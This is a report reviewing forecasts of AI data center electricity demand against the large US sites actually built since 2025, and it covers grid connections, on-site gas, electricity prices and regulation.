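Most other forecasters cover all data centers, including those that do no AI work, and many forecast yearly electricity use instead of capacity. The table gives their 2030 figures in common units. Capacity figures assume 70% utilization, except BloombergNEF's, which is the company's own figure. Where a forecaster didn't publish a percentage, the one shown assumes total US electricity use of 5,500 TWh, the level implied by Berkeley Lab's figures.

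| Forecast for 2030 | Share of US electricity | Yearly use | Average power | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Lab, 2026 | 11.8% (9.5–15.3%) | 649 TWh (521–843) | 74 GW (59–96) | 106 GW (85–137) |
| EPRI, 2026 | 9–17% | 380–790 TWh | 43–90 GW | 62–129 GW |
| BloombergNEF, 2026 | about 12% | about 660 TWh | about 75 GW | 118 GW |
| IEA, 2025 | about 8% | about 430 TWh | 49 GW | 70 GW |
| White paper, AI only | 5.6% | 307 TWh | 35 GW | 50 GW |
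| Ostrovsky, AI only | 11% | 613 TWh | 70 GW | 100 GW |

The conversions are rough. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Berkeley Lab researchers Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) use 50% utilization and get 148 GW of grid connections from the same 649 TWh. That figure is the capacity data centers would request from utilities, including spare capacity for reliability. They also show that higher utilization and idle power for inference servers would raise yearly electricity use by 21% with the same equipment.

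Their model starts from shipments of servers and chips. *Powering Intelligence*, EPRI's newer study by Blanford, Wilson and colleagues, starts from data center projects instead. Its low case includes most projects under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning, while its high case includes all of both and 30% of those in early planning. BloombergNEF also works from the project pipeline and forecasts about 12% of US power, according to Axios' *Future of Energy* (2026). Shipments and projects lead to similar central estimates, which is reassuring and is better corroboration than the white paper's four methods provide. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy* (2026) uses 10% of US generation in 2030 as its baseline and 14% as a high case.

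Comparing these totals with the white paper requires subtracting the electricity used for anything other than AI. If AI's share was 15 to 25%, as EPRI estimates, other data center work used roughly 155 TWh in 2024. If that stays flat, Berkeley Lab's central estimate leaves about 490 TWh for AI, or 80 GW of capacity. The IEA's 2025 forecast leaves 45 GW, and EPRI's range leaves about 37 to 104 GW. These figures are probably a little high, since other uses may grow and EPRI includes cryptocurrency mining. On this evidence, 50 GW was a moderate forecast, and 100 GW is close to the highest of these estimates.

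Data from Smith and colleagues undercut one of the white paper's methods. Smith and colleagues project that yearly shipments of AI chips will rise from 7 million in 2024 to 19 million in 2030, or 18% a year, far below the 70% growth in production. Each newer chip draws more power, which makes up part of the difference. Analysts have cut their forecasts of unit sales in 2030 by as much as half but raised their revenue forecasts, because buyers are moving to fewer, more powerful chips.

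Forecasts of worldwide demand also vary. The IEA now expects electricity use to double by 2030 across all data centers and triple at those focused on AI, while the white paper forecasts tenfold growth in AI capacity. Tripling Epoch's 30 GW would still give 90 GW, so much of the disagreement is about the starting point. Tom's Hardware's *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* (2026) cites an estimate by Gartner, a research firm, that all data centers will use 565 TWh in 2026. The white paper's 100 GW of AI capacity alone would use slightly more than that. For 2035, BloombergNEF's *Data Center Power Demand Is Set to Surge, Raising New Climate Challenges* (2026) forecasts 2,354 TWh, or 7% of the world's electricity.

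### The case for lower demand

In *Understanding AI Energy Use*, Koomey and Masanet argue that all such projections, including the modest ones, deserve caution. Electricity use depends on how much computing people want and how efficiently machines provide it, and both are very hard to predict. Data center electricity use roughly doubled between 2000 and 2005, which led the industry to focus on efficiency, and use then grew very little from 2010 to 2018. AI could follow the same path if customers won't pay what larger models cost to run, or if smaller models turn out to be good enough.

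Forecasters have overestimated computing's electricity use before. Koomey (2026), in *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers*, recalls claims from around 1999 that the internet used 8% of US electricity and that computers would use half of it within 10 to 20 years. The internet's real share was about 1%. Koomey thinks today's conventional forecasts are probably at the high end too, partly because utilities and technology companies have reasons to exaggerate.

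Duplicate requests for grid connections are the clearest example of inflated demand. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Most Data Center Power Requests May Never Materialize* (2026) cites an analysis by the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie, which expects utilities to commit to just 28% of the 1,066 GW requested. That is still about 300 GW, more than twice BloombergNEF's forecast for 2030. PJM, the largest US grid operator, has cut its demand outlook but still expects demand to grow 17% by 2030, according to Energy Connects' *Key US Power Grid Cuts Demand Outlook on Overstated AI Boom*.

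London Economics' objection about chip supply applies more directly to forecasts that start from chips, such as Epoch's and Berkeley Lab's. The consultancy calculated in July 2025 that projections for US data centers in 2030 would require 90% of the world's chip supply, which it called "unrealistic", according to Utility Dive. In BloombergNEF's newer chip scenario, however, chip sales would support 207 GW of added US capacity by 2033, 63 GW more than BloombergNEF expects the country to build. The scenario is meant as an upper bound, but it implies that chips are not the tightest constraint.

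The comparison with 1999 is also weaker than it looks, because the 1999 claims were badly wrong about how much electricity computers were already using. Today's estimates of current use rest on much better data and show growth. The IEA found that data center electricity demand rose 17% in 2025, and faster at AI-focused sites. Koomey accepts that near-term growth in AI will be impressive. The white paper already assumes large efficiency gains, and Koomey and Masanet acknowledge that AI researchers have often used such gains to train bigger models.

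Their argument is stronger for the later years. Chip orders extend only six months to two years ahead, according to Smith and colleagues, so any figure for 2030 depends on purchases nobody has made yet. BloombergNEF raised its 2030 forecast by 52% in about seven months, mainly because developers had announced another 101 GW of projects, and cancellations could lower it just as quickly. Koomey recommends planning for a wide range of scenarios, including some in which AI's electricity use eventually falls. The published ranges are narrower. Even in EPRI's low case, data center electricity use doubles by 2030, and Smith and colleagues deliberately exclude major changes in technology or the market.

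## The data centers built since and the grid that must supply them

A data center that draws hundreds of megawatts is hard to hide, so outsiders can compare the forecasts with actual buildings. Three months after the white paper came out, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced a database of 13 large US sites. The database now covers 99 sites, some abroad.

### How Epoch AI tracks data centers

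According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers find sites through news reports, company announcements and permit records, then study them in satellite images. From above, an AI data center looks much like a warehouse, but usually has cooling equipment outside or on the roof, rows of backup generators and a substation nearby. Almost all the electricity that chips use ends up as heat, so the cooling equipment indicates how much power they can draw. The researchers count the cooling units and their fans, estimate how much heat these can remove, and convert that into IT power. To get facility power, they multiply by about 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other owners, unless they know more about the site.

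If a company discloses how many chips it has installed, the researchers can multiply that number by the power each chip's server draws. This method is more reliable than the cooling estimate. Air-quality permits list backup generators and gas turbines, and often show how many buildings the company plans. For the Abilene site in Texas, estimates from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and the researchers settled on 147 MW.

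About 80% of the IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). A site listed at 1,000 MW could easily have 750 or 1,350 MW. Misidentified equipment can cause bigger errors. Epoch AI's researchers once calculated 1.5 GW for one building in Wisconsin because they mistook its coolers for a more powerful type.

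Satellite images can't show how heavily the chips are used or by whom, and AI companies often keep their rental deals secret. A site's opening date may also be a guess, since Epoch AI assumes by default that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished.

Epoch AI's *Data Centers* puts the 99 sites at 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power. Their average consumption is typically 60 to 80% of capacity, which supports the white paper's assumption of 70%. The database covers an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%. If the other sites use as much power per unit of computing capacity, the world total is about 44 GW of facility power, with a range of 26 to 68 GW. The count based on chip sales gave 30 GW at the end of 2025.

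### What became of the planned sites

An appendix to the white paper lists the largest AI data centers that companies were planning in mid-2025, as independent support for the forecasts. The table compares the plans for the main US projects with Epoch AI's latest estimates. Most of the planned figures are for facility power, so a site built exactly to plan would have somewhat lower IT power.

| Site | Plan in the white paper | IT power, late 2026 | Projected IT power |
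|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis (xAI) | over 1 GW, no date | 1,246 MW | 1,531 MW in early 2027 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, Anthropic) | 450 MW in 2025, later 2.2 GW | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW in March 2028 |
| Abilene, Texas (OpenAI, Oracle) | 1.2 GW in 2026 | 824 MW | – |
| Fairwater, Wisconsin (Microsoft) | 1.5 GW in 2027, possibly canceled | 369 MW | 2,263 MW in May 2028 |
| Hyperion, Louisiana (Meta) | 1.5 GW by the end of 2027, 2 GW by 2030 | 0 MW | 1,117 MW at the end of 2028, 2,064 MW a year later |

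xAI, now called SpaceXAI, began clearing land for Colossus 2 in February 2025. By June 2026 the site had 946 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). This estimate is better supported than most, because it agrees with the chip numbers in SpaceX's stock market filing. Epoch AI's ranking of early November still had New Carlisle in first place, but a later update raised Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW and put it first.

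New Carlisle is part of Project Rainier, which Amazon is building for Anthropic. According to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026), the first seven buildings, with 398 MW of IT power, opened in June 2025, so the first phase was on time. Eleven more buildings have opened since, and another 14 should follow in 2028.

Abilene is the first site of Stargate, OpenAI's data center program with Oracle and SoftBank. Its 824 MW of IT power corresponds to about 1,150 MW of facility power, close to the plan and in the planned year. Epoch AI also tracks an expansion at Abilene that Microsoft is due to use from late 2027. Lockwood's *AI Datacenters* cites a Bloomberg headline about Microsoft renting a Texas data center that OpenAI and Oracle had dropped, probably the same project. The white paper also listed an earlier Stargate plan, a 5 GW campus for OpenAI and Microsoft, as possibly canceled.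 Stargate now spans several sites, and Epoch AI projected in April 2026 that they would together exceed 9 GW by 2029.

The white paper described the future of Microsoft's Wisconsin campus as uncertain because Microsoft had paused work on its later phases in January 2025. The first building opened in April 2026, and Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) describes a new nine-building design for the largest part of the site. The full campus would have about 2.7 GW of facility power in 2028. That is well above the 1.5 GW in the white paper, but smaller and later than the 3.3 GW by late 2027 projected in Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025).

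Hyperion is the clearest case of delay. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected its first phase to open in January 2028. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* (2026) now gives the end of 2028, because that is when the local utility expects to finish two gas plants next to the site. Three of the buildings were already complete in September 2026, so the power supply seems to be holding the project up.

The appendix also mentions Anthropic's prediction that by 2027 frontier training would require a linked cluster drawing 5 GW. There is no sign of such a cluster. The world's five largest AI data centers have 4.4 GW of IT power combined, and each is owned by a different company. Anthropic uses capacity at New Carlisle, at Amazon's sites in Mississippi, at both Colossus sites and elsewhere, but that doesn't mean these sites work as one training cluster.

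Judging by Epoch AI's early forecasts, construction schedules have been too optimistic, but mostly by months. In November 2025, it expected five sites to reach 1 GW of facility power between January and July 2026. Its later estimates, with its usual multipliers applied, put New Carlisle at 1 GW in March instead of January, Colossus 2 in June instead of February, and Abilene by early November instead of July. Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio and Microsoft's site near Atlanta still seem to be slightly short of 1 GW.

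### Large sites and large training runs

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record IT power of a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. That is growth of 2.3 times a year, near the bottom of the white paper's range of 2.2 to 2.9 for training runs and close to its historic baseline. Record computing capacity has grown 3.3 times a year, doubling every seven months. Dividing the second growth rate by the first implies that computation per watt improved by about 43% a year, roughly in the middle of the range the white paper assumed.

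These records are weaker evidence about training runs, because companies rarely devote a whole site to one run. SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor all use Colossus 2, and Data Center World's *Data Center Digest* reports a $6.3 billion deal for the startup Reflection AI to use it too. Anthropic also uses the first Colossus, which xAI built to train Grok. "Scaling Intelligence" warned that companies might build oversized sites to keep their options open. Amazon, for example, could use New Carlisle for inference or smaller models if nobody needed a 2 GW training run.

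In its middle forecast, "Scaling Intelligence" projects that the largest training run will draw about 500 MW in December 2026. Colossus 2 has roughly 1.7 GW of facility power, more than three times as much. The sites are therefore large enough for the forecast to be right, but their capacity doesn't show that anyone has trained a model at that scale.

Growth in the size of the largest data center may be about to slow. If the record kept doubling every ten months, it would reach about 4 GW of IT power by May 2028, but Epoch AI expects the largest site by then to be Fairwater, with 2.3 GW, which would mean growth of only about 1.5 times a year. However, the database includes only projects already under construction. xAI took 16 months to go from bare land to 946 MW, so a company could still start a larger site in 2027 and have it working by mid-2028.

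None of the planned sites comes close to 4 GW, the low end of the forecast for a single training run in 2030. Companies that want to do a run that large will have to build a bigger site than any now under construction, or link several sites.

### Training across several sites

The white paper advises utilities to plan for both possibilities and to use flexible demand, on-site power plants and storage, but they can't learn from it which sites will be linked or how soon.

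During training, groups of chips process different parts of the data and calculate how the model should change. They must combine their results frequently so that they all continue from the same version of the model. When the groups are in different cities, the results take longer to travel, and sending them requires a lot of fiber-optic capacity. EPRI's paper concludes that sites thousands of miles apart could in principle stay synchronized, though training would be somewhat less efficient.

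How much it helps to link data centers depends on the distance between them. Linking sites 15 to 50 miles apart, as Google reportedly has, avoids the limits of a single grid connection, but the sites may still depend on the same utility. Linking sites in different grid regions would also avoid regional shortages of generation and transmission.

In October 2025, Epoch AI published a design by Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov for a 10 GW training run across a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometers. Each site would need about 830 MW on average, and several companies have already shown they can build sites that large. Sevilla and Troynikov still thought developers would probably expand single sites to several gigawatts before turning to decentralized training.

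Companies are already preparing for distributed supercomputing. Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft's Global AI Infrastructure* describes the Fairwater sites as a blueprint for it. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* reports that Google has clusters of campuses around Omaha and around Columbus, Ohio. It cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the Columbus cluster has over 1 GW of computing capacity, about half of it for AI.

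Spreading a training run across several sites replaces one extremely large grid connection with several smaller but very large ones, each of which must still go through the local approval process.

### Cutting demand at peak hours

Because utilities size the grid for peak demand, much of its capacity is idle the rest of the time. A data center that cut its demand during peak hours could use existing plants and lines without adding to the peak. Ostrovsky gives an estimate of 76 GW for the spare capacity the grid would have if data centers gave up 0.25% of their annual consumption this way. That is more than the white paper's forecast for AI power demand in the United States.

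A cut of 0.25% is equivalent to shutting down for 22 hours a year, or running at half power for 44 hours. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of a data center at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. If everything lasted five years, that would be $7.6 billion a year. The cut should therefore cost about 0.25% of that, or $19 million, which is far less than the cost of waiting even a month for a grid connection.

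But Ostrovsky points out that if this were easy, data centers would already be doing it. In a synchronized training run, cutting power to some of the chips can hold up all the others. The hours when the grid needs relief may also come at bad moments for users. And 76 GW is a total for the whole grid, which wouldn't necessarily help a site where the local lines are too small.

EPRI's DCFlex program is testing how well data center flexibility works in practice. Its first field trials, in Lenoir, North Carolina, in Phoenix and in Paris, had recently started when the white paper came out, according to EPRI's press release. By February 2026, EPRI counted more than 60 members and nine demonstrations. These counts show wide interest, but not how much demand a data center would cut during a week of extreme heat, when the utility would be relying on it.

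### On-site gas and its pollution

A company that can't get a grid connection soon enough can generate its own power, usually with gas turbines. xAI used turbines to get a 140 MW data center running in Memphis in 122 days. For Colossus 2, it put the turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster. Once a data center is connected, on-site plants and batteries can also help the grid by letting the data center switch to its own supply when demand peaks.

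The biggest projects now often plan to operate without the grid. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026) found that the largest proposals in the first half of 2026 still featured fully off-grid generation. Another issue of Data Center World's *Data Center Digest* reports that NextEra, an energy company, secured $3.3 billion in public funding for 10 GW of new gas capacity in Texas and Pennsylvania.

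This speed has harmed people in Memphis. xAI's turbines at the first Colossus reportedly lacked pollution controls. University of Tennessee researchers found in an analysis for TIME that nitrogen dioxide rose sharply in nearby neighborhoods after xAI installed the turbines. Turbines are a known source of the gas, which can aggravate respiratory diseases. The harm is local, and many data centers are far from towns or run on grid power.

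Gas also affects the climate. Ostrovsky estimates that non-renewable sources supplied about 60% of data centers' electricity in 2020 and 65% in 2026, compared with 57% for the US grid as a whole. Data centers still produce less than 1% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions.

### Electricity prices and connection rules

Data centers can raise or lower electricity prices. If a utility has spare capacity, a large new customer helps cover the utility's fixed costs, so everyone else can pay less. If the utility has to build new plants and lines, other customers may pay for some of them.

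The evidence on how data centers affect electricity prices is mixed so far. A 2025 Berkeley Lab study found that states where demand grew faster tended to have lower retail prices. Virginia, Oregon and Iowa, which have some of the highest concentrations of data centers, often had smaller price increases than the national average between 2020 and 2025. This doesn't prove that data centers lowered prices, since developers may choose states where power is cheap and plentiful.

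More recent wholesale prices look worse. In the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, they were 76% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase (19 percentage points) to data centers. Some observers instead blame flawed demand forecasts by the regional grid operator. Texas relies less on forecasts to set prices, and its prices rose much less despite many new data centers. But forecasts of data center demand can raise prices before the data centers are built, so the two explanations partly overlap.

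Companies can avoid some of the conflict by paying in advance. Microsoft says it is prepaying for energy and infrastructure in Wisconsin to keep prices stable, according to w.media's *Microsoft’s US$ 3.3 billion Wisconsin data center goes live ahead of schedule*.

Regulators have also begun to write special rules for very large customers. A Texas law of June 2025, Senate Bill 6, requires new loads of 75 MW or more to be ready to cut demand in a grid emergency. In October 2025, the US Department of Energy asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission, to set national rules for connecting loads above 20 MW. The department proposed faster reviews for customers that accept cuts or bring their own generation, much as EPRI recommends. That December, FERC ordered PJM to write clearer rules for data centers located next to power plants. Data Center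 World described further FERC action in 2026 as a "grid crackdown".

### Whether power will limit AI

The argument that power will hold AI back is mainly about time. EPRI warns that data centers go up much faster than the grid can expand, and Ostrovsky describes grid connections as a bottleneck that has already pushed companies into generating their own power. To do that, they must obtain turbines, and Hyperion shows that finished buildings can end up waiting for a gas plant.

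Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. Josh You, one of the white paper's principal investigators, was among the four authors. Ostrovsky makes a similar case based on the low cost of energy compared with hardware. At $100 per megawatt-hour, electricity for a data center with a gigawatt of IT power would cost about $0.8 billion a year, roughly a tenth of the $7.6 billion for the site and its chips. Even if the price of power doubled, the total would rise by less than 10%. A company that can afford the chips can also afford expensive power, including from gas turbines or solar panels with batteries.

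The sites built since 2025 mostly support Epoch AI's view. Three have passed 1 GW, all later than Epoch AI forecast, but by no more than about four months. The argument is weaker for the whole industry, because high prices determine who gets the available turbines and transformers but don't immediately increase how many can be made. Paying more therefore works well for the first few gigawatts, but not if every company tries to buy tens of gigawatts' worth of equipment at once.

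It also assumes that the companies still have money to spend. In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that capital spending by five of the largest cloud and technology companies was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Its case study of Anthropic, published in August, concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.
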